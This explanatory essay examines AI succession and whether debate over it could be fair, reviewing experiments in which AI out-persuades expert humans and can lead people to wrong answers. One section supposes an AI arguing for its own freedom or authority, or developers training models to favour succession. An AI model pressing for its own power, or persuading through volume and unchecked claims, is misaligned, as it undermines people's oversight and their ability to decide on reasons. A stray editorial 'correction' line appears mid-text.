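# AI persuasion and the fairness of deliberation about AI succession

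## The succession question and three standards of fair deliberation

AI succession means AI systems replacing humans as the ones who direct the long-run future. Humans might die out, or they might live on while AI systems make the important decisions. A successionist thinks that this change would be good, or that it would be right to bring it about. Succession could happen through a hand-off, which is a deliberate transfer of most high-stakes decisions from humans to AI systems. It could also happen without such a decision, through conquest or through many small delegations whose combined effect nobody tracks.

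Only the hand-off gives people a proposal to debate, and until recently one could assume that everyone in the debate would argue with roughly human ability. By 2026, experimenters had found that AI systems changed people's minds in text conversations more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. If that ability carries over to succession, one side may have a persuasive asymmetry in its favour, meaning a lasting difference between the parties in their ability to change the minds of those who decide. But almost none of the experiments asked anyone about succession, and an effect measured on opinions about taxes, for example, supports only an inference about a debate over a hand-off.

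### Welcoming, refusing and deferring

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is among the most outspoken successionists. In September 2025 he gathered an invited audience in New York to discuss a "Worthy Successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. The journalist Sigal Samuel reported his argument in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella starts from the idea that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. Humans have it now, but perhaps AI could take it much further, having experiences and creating forms of value that humans cannot imagine. If so, he argues, loyalty to the human species stands in the way of a greater good. His argument depends on AI systems being conscious, which nobody has shown, and on the view that we should maximise value regardless of who enjoys it. An older version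 appeals to evolution. In Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalls the Google co-founder Larry Page arguing in 2015 that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. This version has a logical gap, because showing that a step is natural does not show that it is desirable.

*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "The trouble with this version is that 'natural' does not get anyone to 'desirable'."*

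Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, rejects succession even by an AI that would score higher on an impartial count. In *Why I am not a successionist* she prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, more slowly and with fewer total "utils" (units of well-being in a utilitarian sum). She concedes that building a worthy AI successor would be worth trying if human extinction were nearly inevitable, so she can grant that an AI future has some value and still decline to choose it. Samuel reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that value is always value to someone and that "we're valuable to us". Replying to Elon Musk, Page called this kind of view speciesism, an unjustified preference for one's own species. Samuel also concedes that humans will not look the same in a million years, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants humanity to stay in charge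 as it is. For that reason, Samuel finds the advice to "remain human" insufficient.

The philosopher William MacAskill would put the decision off. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he observes that members of every generation have felt sure what a perfect society would look like, and that their descendants found the mistakes obvious. He expects our own visions to be just as flawed. Putting the decision off leaves open whether AI systems should one day direct the future, and avoids settling the question while we know so little. But it also keeps humans in charge in the meantime, which a successionist who believes that AI systems already suffer under human control will see as a drawback.

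### An AI that matters and an AI whose goals are good

Arguments for succession often start from the inner life of the AI. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, separated two claims that such arguments tend to conflate: that an AI is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter for its own sake, and that it has goals we would be glad to see achieved. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later commentary on Christiano's post, describes the relation between the two as complex and subtle, and either claim can be true without the other. A system that suffers whenever it fails to turn another planet into paper clips would deserve some consideration, but it would be a terrible ruler. It is also possible that a system with no experiences would work reliably for a world full of thriving people and animals.

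Christiano's test for a "good successor" concerns an AI's goals. An AI passes if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI aligned with human wishes. If extinction is worth zero and the aligned outcome is worth one, the successor's future has to be worth at least 0.9. Whether the AI can be hurt matters to this calculation only so far as its welfare is part of the future it would build.

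A speaker can exploit the gap between deserving decent treatment and deserving power. If an AI describes its fear of deletion so well that an audience comes to care about it, the audience has learned at most that it should not treat the AI cruelly. Most people think they owe dogs that much without thinking dogs should have a say in government. Christiano worried that too much sympathy could mislead people about which AI systems to build, particularly once developers can optimise a system to seem sympathetic. He thought corporations were as good a comparison for AI as children, because people make corporations too, and a corporation can grow powerful while pursuing something its makers never valued for its own sake.

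The two claims overlap in places. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* lists features that would make AI more acceptable as a successor. One is consciousness, and he notes that existing AI systems have nothing resembling the brain waves that seem closely linked to it in humans. He also wants AIs to be distinct individuals, with curiosity and art beyond what any goal-seeking machine would need. Consciousness is relevant to whether the successors matter, and curiosity and art are more relevant to what they would do with the universe.

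A society also cannot deal with one claim and forget the other. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that AI development risks both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. They think that if we do create systems that merit moral consideration, avoiding both dangers at once would be extremely challenging. An honest advocate for AI could fairly press that point, but it would not establish that the AI should rule.

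### The long reflection

The best-known plan for deferral is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity secures its survival and deliberates before making irreversible choices about the future. Toby Ord set it out in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, which is the risk of extinction or of some other permanent destruction of humanity's potential. As one review summarises the plan, humanity first reaches "existential security" and then works out what its best kind of future would be. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI alone at one in ten, so safety comes first. In a Future of Life Institute interview, he explained that for now we need to avoid the worlds that are "clearly among the worst", and can leave discovering the fundamental nature of goodness for later.

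Waiting is especially important before irreversible steps, because a society that later notices a mistake cannot correct it. MacAskill made this point in a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, warning that locking in today's best guesses risks locking in errors we cannot yet see.

Suppose, for illustration, that the future lasts a billion years and reflection takes a thousand. If value accrues evenly, the delay loses one millionth of the future's value, and reflection is worthwhile if it raises the expected value of the final choice by more than that. Now add a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction per century. Over ten centuries, the expected loss is about 1% of the future's value, ten thousand times as much. The case for patience therefore depends heavily on achieving safety first, as Ord wants. But reaching safety might itself require permanent choices before that reflection begins,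 such as a system of global policing that later stifles the debate.

Advocates do not insist that the reflection last a thousand years. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence, argues that Ord never intended an exact proposal and that freezing progress for a millennium while people sit and think is untenable. It defends the similar view that there should be no major transformation of the universe until people have thought hard about it. This leaves much unspecified, including who takes part and how anyone would know that the reflection had finished.

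MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of "viatopia", his word for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future even though people don't yet know what that future is. He lists several conditions that might help, including keeping many options open and structuring collective deliberation so that better arguments and ideas win out over time. Persuasive asymmetry threatens the last condition, because a long debate corrects errors only if good arguments tend to gain support. If the more skilful party gains support regardless of the merits, a longer debate may just give that party more time to persuade people.

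### Who would hold the advantage

An AI system might argue on its own behalf that it deserves freedom or authority, either because it has something like a wish for them or because its training led it to produce such arguments.

People might also use AI to argue. A successionist group could have a model draft its speeches and answer every critic within seconds, and so could a group that wants humans to stay in charge. The group with the better model, or more money to run it, would have an advantage. Equal access would shrink that advantage if the model argues equally well for both sides.

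That proviso points to the developer, because companies can decide which positions a model will defend and how it talks about its own nature. They do this through post-training, further training after the model has learned from text in general. Samuel saw people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's symposium. Their attendance shows some interest in succession within those companies, but it isn't evidence that any of them slants its models towards it. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks that few people favour AI over humans in this way but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". A developer with the opposite conviction could use the same power to train a model to deny having any interests.

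These cases can look identical to the person being persuaded, who in each case receives a fluent text that is hard to answer. The asymmetry matters in all of them, so one can ask whether the debate is fair without first settling whether AI systems have interests of their own.

### Three standards of fairness

Democratic theorists have long disagreed about what makes a deliberation fair, and three of their standards are useful here.

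*Equal voice* requires that each side have the same chance to speak. Much of its appeal is that an organiser can check it with a clock and a list of speakers.

*Equal capability* requires that each side have a comparable ability to influence the result. Jack Knight and James Johnson defended a standard of this kind in their 1997 essay "What Sort of Political Equality Does Deliberative Democracy Require?" They drew on the economist Amartya Sen, who judged equality by what people can do with their resources. A right to speak is of little use to someone who cannot put a claim in terms that others will take seriously. Knight and Johnson asked for equal opportunity to influence rather than equal influence, since a good argument should persuade more people than a bad one. The standard is hard to apply because, when one speaker persuades more people than another, an observer has to work out how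 much of the difference came from the speakers' abilities and how much from their arguments.

*Responsiveness to reasons* requires that the better argument determine the outcome. Jürgen Habermas wrote of the "unforced force of the better argument", and described an ideal discussion in which anyone affected may take part and question any claim, and nobody is coerced. Real discussions only approach this ideal. Checking whether a discussion met the standard is harder still, because a judge must assess which argument was better without relying on which one won.

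In ordinary life, a procedure can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. A barrister and a nervous litigant may each get twenty minutes, which gives them equal voice but does little to meet the other standards. Reasons may still decide the case if the judge isn't swayed by the barrister's polish. A lottery gives everyone the same influence over the result but ignores reasons.

### Sanders's objection

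In "Against Deliberation" (1997), Lynn Sanders criticized the idea that a debate becomes democratic once everyone may join it. She cited studies of American juries in which jurors disproportionately chose white, male, college-educated people to lead them, and higher-status jurors talked more. Some citizens are practiced at making arguments that sound reasonable, whether or not the arguments are any good, while listeners discount others however well they argue. Appeals to calm and rational discussion can then strengthen those who already dominate, because their way of speaking sets the standard for what counts as reasonable. Sanders proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people tell the group about their own experience without first having to fit it to a common purpose.

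Defenders of deliberation have answered in several ways. Iris Marion Young, who shared much of the criticism, wanted deliberation to include storytelling and rhetoric as well as formal argument. Christopher Karpowitz and Tali Mendelberg looked at decision rules. In *The Silent Sex* (2014), they found that women who were outnumbered in small groups spoke far less than their share under majority rule, and that requiring unanimity narrowed the gap. Robert Luskin and colleagues questioned how often domination happens. In 2022 they examined twenty-one Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material and talks in moderated groups, and found no consistent movement towards the views of the more advantaged members.

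These replies show that design can manage inequalities among human participants, but extending them to AI is a shaky inference. Balanced briefings and a good moderator may cope with differences in education and confidence, but the polls did not include a speaker far more capable than everyone else. Testimony raises a different problem, because a language model can write a moving first-person story as easily as an argument, and whether the story reports any experience depends on the unsettled question of moral patienthood.

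### Persuasion, manipulation and how to measure an effect

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by deceiving them. Persuasion, as distinct from manipulation, works through reasons the person can inspect. A rough test is whether the influence would survive if the person learned exactly how it worked. A false statistic usually fails this test. Selective use of true facts is harder to classify, because an advocate who leaves out inconvenient facts tells no lie, but the listener might still feel cheated on finding out. Even a perfectly enforced ban on manipulation would not remove the asymmetry in persuasive skill, since a strong persuader can win honestly.

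Experimenters measure persuasion without having to decide where that line falls. They typically ask people how far they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and assign them at random either to talk with a persuader or to have no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement afterwards:

persuasive effect = average with the conversation − average without it

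If the averages are 56 and 50, the effect is 6 percentage points. The comparison group matters because opinions can shift for other reasons, including simply answering the question twice. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation starts.

An average shift of six points could mean that everyone moved by six, or that one person in ten moved by sixty. In a vote, a uniform shift of six changes the votes of only those who were just below the threshold, so it may or may not change the result. The average also doesn't measure whether people moved towards the truth, and researchers have to question them again later to learn whether the change lasted.

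In an invented example, an assembly is considering a hand-off. Agreement averages 40 points among people who hear neither side. An AI arguing for the hand-off raises it to 52 among its listeners, and a human arguing against lowers it to 36 in a separate group. Both speakers had fifteen minutes and neither deceived anyone, so the debate satisfies equal voice. The AI shifted agreement by 12 points and the human by 4, but this doesn't prove unequal capability, because the AI may have had the better case. To test this, the organisers swap the sides and use fresh listeners. The AI, now arguing against, lowers agreement by 11 points, and the human, arguing for, raises it by 4. The AI was more persuasive on both sides, so the debate fails equal capability. The scores don't show whether the better argument decided the outcome. The AI may have found the best reasons for each position, or it may have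 made weak reasons look strong.

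## AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Until the middle of 2025, experiments suggested on the whole that AI systems changed people's minds about as well as other people did. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the seven studies that met its strict criteria for a direct comparison, with 17,422 participants. It measured the difference in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the AI group and the human group divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The pooled difference was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that the data leave plausible) from −0.05 to 0.09. There was therefore no clear difference overall, and a large average difference was unlikely.

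That average covers very mixed results. About three quarters of the variation between them reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message with no conversation, and five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies year by year, those from 2021 and 2022 leaned towards the human persuaders, and later ones raised the average to slightly above zero. Their combined analysis also suggested that AI does better, relative to humans, in conversation than in one-off messages, but it estimates six coefficients from twelve results, and they warn that it may overfit.

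Even single AI messages were sometimes more persuasive than those written by experts. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, showed 4,955 Americans messages on vaccine mandates, deportations and election rigging, some by GPT-4 and some by professional political consultants. GPT-4's ordinary messages beat the consultants' by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The whole lead came from messages on the right-leaning side of each issue, so it might reflect the consultants' weakness on that side as much as GPT-4's skill.

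The AI had a clearer lead when it could hold a conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people answer ten two-option questions while chatting online with a human or AI partner. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

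Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human partners 59.9%. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%) than for right ones (88.6% against 85.1%). People who took the quiz alone got 70% right. Accuracy rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55% when it argued for the wrong one.

This result was only partly replicated in a follow-up with a different model, DeepSeek v3. Overall compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with humans on the same types of question, a difference that chance could explain. DeepSeek was more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2%). The follow-up had no human partners of its own, so the human figures come from the first experiment, and participants were not randomly assigned to DeepSeek or a human.

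Claude's lead over the humans also shrank as the quiz went on. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly one point per question, almost entirely on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance with Claude was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Quiz takers who resisted a human partner in the same way showed no such drop. People seem able to learn to discount an AI persuader when they have some way to tell that it is misleading them. A debate about AI succession would offer few such chances, since nobody has an answer key for whether AI systems should direct the future. The quiz did not cover succession, so applying its results to that debate is an inference.

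### The humans AI had to beat

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, set out to answer the objection that the humans in earlier experiments were mostly amateurs. They recruited the best human persuaders they could find, paid them well and let them prepare. Between October 2025 and May 2026 they ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees, the people whose opinions the persuaders were trying to change.

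In each of the first three experiments, persuadees rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the stance again. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders were ordinary frontier models, among them Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to rely on information.

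The human persuaders included a representative sample of British online workers. To find better persuaders, the researchers held a four-round elimination tournament in which 1,154 people competed across 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four had been world champions and eleven had been continental champions. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

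The debaters voted on which ten stances they expected to argue most persuasively, and everyone else then argued for the same ten. Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers all competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how well they did relative to the AI. In the first experiment, these bonuses came to about £159 per debater.

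| Persuaders | Number | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
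| Debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of research and 7 of practice in total, plus coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. Human expertise added little. The champion debaters' effect was 3.6 points larger than that of random online workers, but still 4.6 points smaller than the AI's. The canvassers, who were paid £140 an hour, did about as well as the amateurs who had won a tournament.

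Averages might hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect. None of the 318 estimates, which cover 275 people because coached debaters count twice, exceeded AI's average. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, about 4 points below AI's average. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI at the usual threshold, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

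Everyone argued for the same stances, so the AI's lead can't come from an easier position, and nobody had to swap sides as in the previous section's invented assembly. This is about as direct a test of equal capability as one could ask for, and the humans were less persuasive than the AI on ten questions of British policy. Applying that result to a hand-off is a fairly large extrapolation, since people may hold their views on humanity's future more firmly or more loosely than their views on policy.

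AI's lead was larger among people who initially agreed less with the stance, at 8.7 points for those at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for those at the 75th. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 for those who knew more. If both patterns carried over to a proposal for a hand-off, AI persuaders would have a relatively large advantage in arguing for it, because many listeners would start out opposed and few would have read much about it.

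### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Board-game players have improved by studying the AI systems that beat them, and perhaps persuaders could do the same. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could argue with the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their old conversations, marked with how far each had shifted the listener, and ask at any point what the AI would have written in their place.

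The debaters did change how they argued. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so coaching may have done nothing at all. Comparing the debaters with the AI in the same experiment each time, the gap went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after. (The table's 4.6 for uncoached debaters comes from pooling three experiments.)

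In one arm of the second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to a debater's rate of producing text, which they call throughput. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In this arm, the AI wrote about 55 words per message and replied after an average delay of 92 seconds.

When the AI had to write as little and as slowly as a champion debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The slowed AI did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted one. So the AI did not need to write better sentences than a champion debater to win, which makes limits on speed and length an obvious candidate for a debating rule. Still, even a slowed AI would have an advantage over most people who might sit on an assembly,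 because it tied with some of the best-prepared debaters in the world after they had studied its methods for eight hours.

### Thirty-seven claims against twelve

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that writing more, and faster, makes the AI more persuasive by letting it pack in more facts. An automated system extracted from every message each claim that someone could in principle check, then checked it by searching the web. "Rents rose by 8% last year" would count as a claim, but "renters deserve better" would not. Claim density is the number of such claims in a conversation.

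The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12. If the AI persuades people mainly through its claims, slowing it should mainly make the conversation less informative, and listeners' ratings fit this. Their ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of feeling understood and enjoying the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points, and the slowed AI seemed more human to them than the unrestricted one.

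The account also predicts that conditions with more claims will show larger persuasive effects, whether the persuader is a human or an AI. Across the thirteen conditions in the first two experiments, claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The fit was about as close among the human conditions alone and among the AI conditions alone. The fit uses a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the number of claims adds roughly the same amount to the effect. An increase from 12 claims to 37, a little over one and a half doublings, came with 4.2 extra points, or about two and a half points per doubling.

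If AI wins because it makes more claims, its lead should disappear when humans and AI make claims at the same density. In a further analysis that held claim density constant, the remaining difference was about 1 point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence, but it doesn't settle the mechanism. Thirteen condition averages will usually fall closer to a line than thousands of individual conversations would. Nobody varied the number of claims on its own, since the handicap changed length, delay and claims together. The tie also doesn't quite fit the theory. The coaching figures imply that debaters went from about three claims per conversation to between four and five, yet they matched a slowed AI making twelve. At two and a half points per doubling of claims, the AI should have been 3 or 4 points ahead. Perhaps humans make each claim more persuasive, or choose their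 claims better. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude only that claim density may account for much of AI's advantage, which seems about right.

Part of the effect might instead come from listeners arguing back less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were chatting with a person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. Hackenburg's participants weren't told they were talking to an AI, but they may well have guessed when 294-word replies arrived instantly. The slowed AI seemed more human, so it may have provoked more resistance as well as offering fewer facts. Nobody has separated these two explanations.

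Accurate claims alone accounted for 75% of the variation, compared with 89% for all claims. Listeners were also very poor at spotting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot.

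The psychologist Tom Stafford, replying to the June version of the paper that Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) quotes, calls persuasion by facts "good news for human reasonableness, not bad". He reasons that if persuaders need evidence, reality limits what anyone can talk people into. That would hold if listeners could tell real evidence from made-up evidence, but in these conversations they mostly couldn't. The limit therefore depends on how truthful the AI is, and while some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, others were far less accurate.

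It also matters how the extra claims persuade listeners, and the data fit several explanations. Each claim might persuade the listener a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. In the second case, the listener is still responding to a reason, which the AI has helped them find. In the third, they are responding to the number of claims, and a debate decided that way would fail the standard of responsiveness to reasons even if every claim were true.

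The mechanism could shrink or widen an AI's lead in arguments about succession. There are plenty of checkable claims to make about British housing or healthcare, but much of the argument over succession is about values, or about questions such as AI consciousness that a web search can't settle. An AI might have fewer checkable claims to make there, so its lead might shrink. But it could also cite dozens of facts about extinction risk, government failure and medical progress, and leave the listener with the impression that they had settled a question of values. No experiment has tested which of these would happen.

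### Conviction as a rival explanation

Liu and colleagues explain their quiz results differently. They counted hedges such as "maybe", boosters such as "deeply", and maximizers such as "absolutely" and "completely", and estimated how much of Claude's lead each kind of word explained. Maximizers were the only kind that Claude used more than humans did and that also went with greater compliance, so only they could explain the lead. On this account, people follow Claude because it sounds certain, and they take certainty as a sign of knowledge.

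Even in the study's own data, maximizers accounted for only about 1.5 percentage points of compliance, roughly a fifth of Claude's advantage. Claude also wrote more than the humans did, 70 words per chat compared with 14. This difference accounted for an estimated 6.5 points, but the estimate was so imprecise that an effect of zero was still just about possible. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude but persuaded fewer people.

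Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone explained AI's lead in their conversations, and found little support for the idea. Their AI persuaders used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the humans did, and adjusting for all three did not reduce AI's lead. A confident tone may still help in a quick quiz, where the listener has little else to judge by, but the number of claims looks like the better explanation for AI's lead in a 14-minute argument about policy.

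Warmth doesn't seem to close the gap for the humans either. In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders said they relied more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. Those conversations still trailed AI by 6.0 points and worked no better than the ones built on information. This is discouraging for Lynn Sanders's hope that testimony might offset an advantage in formal argument, at least between strangers typing to each other. Sanders also wanted testimony because it lets people be heard, which a shift in opinion doesn't measure.

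### Raising money for Save the Children

Reporting an opinion on a slider takes little commitment, so the fourth experiment tested whether persuasion could get people to donate money. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to doubt that the AI's lead would carry over, because in earlier work information-dense conversations had been worse at moving people to political action. They partnered with Appco UK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the same charity. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After the conversation, the person being persuaded could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

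People who had talked with Claude gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave. The people being persuaded rated Claude above the canvassers on every quality measured, including empathy.

The canvassers were arguing for their own cause, and the outcome was behaviour, which answers the objection that people were just giving the survey answers they thought were wanted. But participants were giving up only a pound that they had held for a few minutes, and the canvassers, who usually persuade by talking, had to type. An assembly member who votes for a hand-off gives up something far more significant, and we can only guess whether the same facts-and-impact approach would work on them.

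### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers contacted all participants again. In the first three experiments, 2,782 persuadees rated their stances again, between five and ten months after the conversation. Among those people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). On donations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect after about four and a half months. Unlike the main experiments, this follow-up was not preregistered.

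Most of the AI's effect had faded, so a society that waited a year before voting would decide with something close to its original opinions. Yet a single 15-minute chat still had a small effect after most of a year, which is hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please the researchers. The decay is also slight evidence against the idea that AI persuades by overwhelming people. Psychologists generally find that opinions fade faster when people adopt them without much thought, and the AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its initial size as the humans' did (14% versus 5%).

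Under the plan for a long reflection, people would talk with AI systems many times over years of deliberation. The follow-up can't show how repeated conversations would change the effect. They might renew it each time it faded, strengthen it, or weaken it, as happened over ten questions in the quiz. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the things they don't know.

The researchers acknowledge other gaps. Their persuadees were paid volunteers, and although AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, people who would never sign up might react differently. They did not test AI against experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. All the conversations were in text, where a persuader's standing and presence count for less, though the researchers cite work in which video added only a little to the effect of political messages. The study also does not show whether anyone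 would give an AI 14 minutes of attention without being paid.

Two of the limitations seem especially important for an assembly. First, the persuaders were strangers to their listeners, whereas members of an assembly get to know one another, and a trusted colleague may be more persuasive than any stranger. Second, the researchers stopped human persuaders from pasting in text or typing while waiting for a reply, in order to keep out AI-written material. If AI wins by making more claims, some of the measured gap may come from these restrictions, because a human campaigner with a folder of prepared answers could deliver far more claims than one writing each message from scratch.

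### An assembly of one hundred

An average shift of 13 points doesn't show how many people change sides, so it is hard to translate into votes. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose an AI converts 48% of the people who begin opposed to its stance, while human persuaders convert between 24% and 34%, depending on their skill.

Suppose an assembly of 100 people is considering a hand-off, with 30 in favour and 70 opposed. One persuader speaks privately with each opponent, and then the assembly votes.

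- With an AI persuader: 30 + 0.48 × 70 = 63.6, so about 64 in favour.
- With the least skilful human: 30 + 0.24 × 70 = 46.8, so about 47 in favour.
- With the most skilful human: 30 + 0.34 × 70 = 53.8, so about 54 in favour.

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that no supporter drops away, that AI's lead on UK policy issues would carry over to succession in some form, and that the opponents hear only one side. A real assembly would hear the other side too, possibly from an equally capable AI, and its members would talk among themselves.

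The voting rule makes a large difference. A bare majority requires 21 converts out of 70, or 30%, which is in the middle of the assumed human range. Human persuaders could therefore win or lose depending on which of them took part, while the AI would win comfortably. A two-thirds majority requires 37 converts, or 53%, and even the AI would fall just short.

The date of the vote could matter even more. Suppose conversions fade at the same rate as AI's average effect, so 14% of them last. This is a crude assumption, because the average can shrink without a proportional number of people changing sides. About 5 of the AI's 34 converts would still be in favour ten months later, and support in the assembly would fall back to roughly 35 votes out of 100. If the assembly had already voted for an irreversible hand-off, the other 29 would have changed their minds too late to undo it.

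## Arguments fitted to the listener and models trained to persuade

A persuader who speaks privately with each member of an assembly can also give each one a different argument. Tailoring, or personalisation, means fitting an argument to what the persuader knows about its reader. Human campaigners can do this for a few people at a time, while a language model can do it for everyone at almost no cost. Developers, and others with far fewer resources, can also train a model specifically to change minds.

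Three studies from 2025 seem to conflict on how much tailoring helps. In the first, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than people only when it had personal information about its listeners. In the second, AI accounts on Reddit were about equally persuasive with and without such information. In the third, by far the largest, tailoring added less than half a point on a 100-point scale. The results differ mostly because the studies compared the tailored AI with different things.

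### Six facts about the other debater

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) ran 600 short online debates with 900 Americans. Each participant debated either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant (gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation). The topics were ones on which people held weak opinions, such as keeping the penny, medium opinions, or strong opinions, such as considering race in college admissions. There were 50 debates for each of the twelve combinations of opponent, access to personal information and opinion strength.

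Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 and then learned which side they had to argue. After a ten-minute debate with openings, rebuttals and conclusions, they rated their agreement again. Compared with debating a human who had no personal data about them, debating GPT-4 when it used such data to tailor its arguments raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). GPT-4 without the data raised the odds by 21.9%, and humans with the data lowered them by 15.7%, but chance could explain either of those results.

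The paper also expresses the main result by saying that tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time, "given that they were not equally persuasive". That condition is easy to miss. The odds of an outcome are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose that 30% of people who debate a human finish above some chosen level of agreement, so the odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Raising the odds by 81.2% gives 0.78, which is a probability of about 44%. Now pick at random one person who debated GPT-4 and one who debated a human:

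- Only GPT-4's listener finishes above the level: 0.44 × 0.70, about 31% of pairs.
- Only the human's listener does: 0.30 × 0.56, about 17%.
- Both or neither do: the remaining 52%.

GPT-4 therefore wins 31 of the 48 pairs that have a winner, or 64.4% before the counts are rounded. The starting figure of 30% doesn't affect this share, which always equals the odds ratio divided by one plus the odds ratio, or 1.812/2.812. Fewer pairs would tie on the full five-point scale, but the 64.4% still excludes ties, so it doesn't mean that GPT-4 won nearly two-thirds of all debates.

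The opinion changes behind these odds were small. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, people who debated a human moved an average of 0.22 points away from their opponent's position, while people who debated a GPT-4 that tailored its arguments to them moved 0.14 points towards it. More than half of the gap between the two groups therefore came from people moving away from human opponents. Participants wrote out their own case before reading their opponent's, which may have strengthened their original views.

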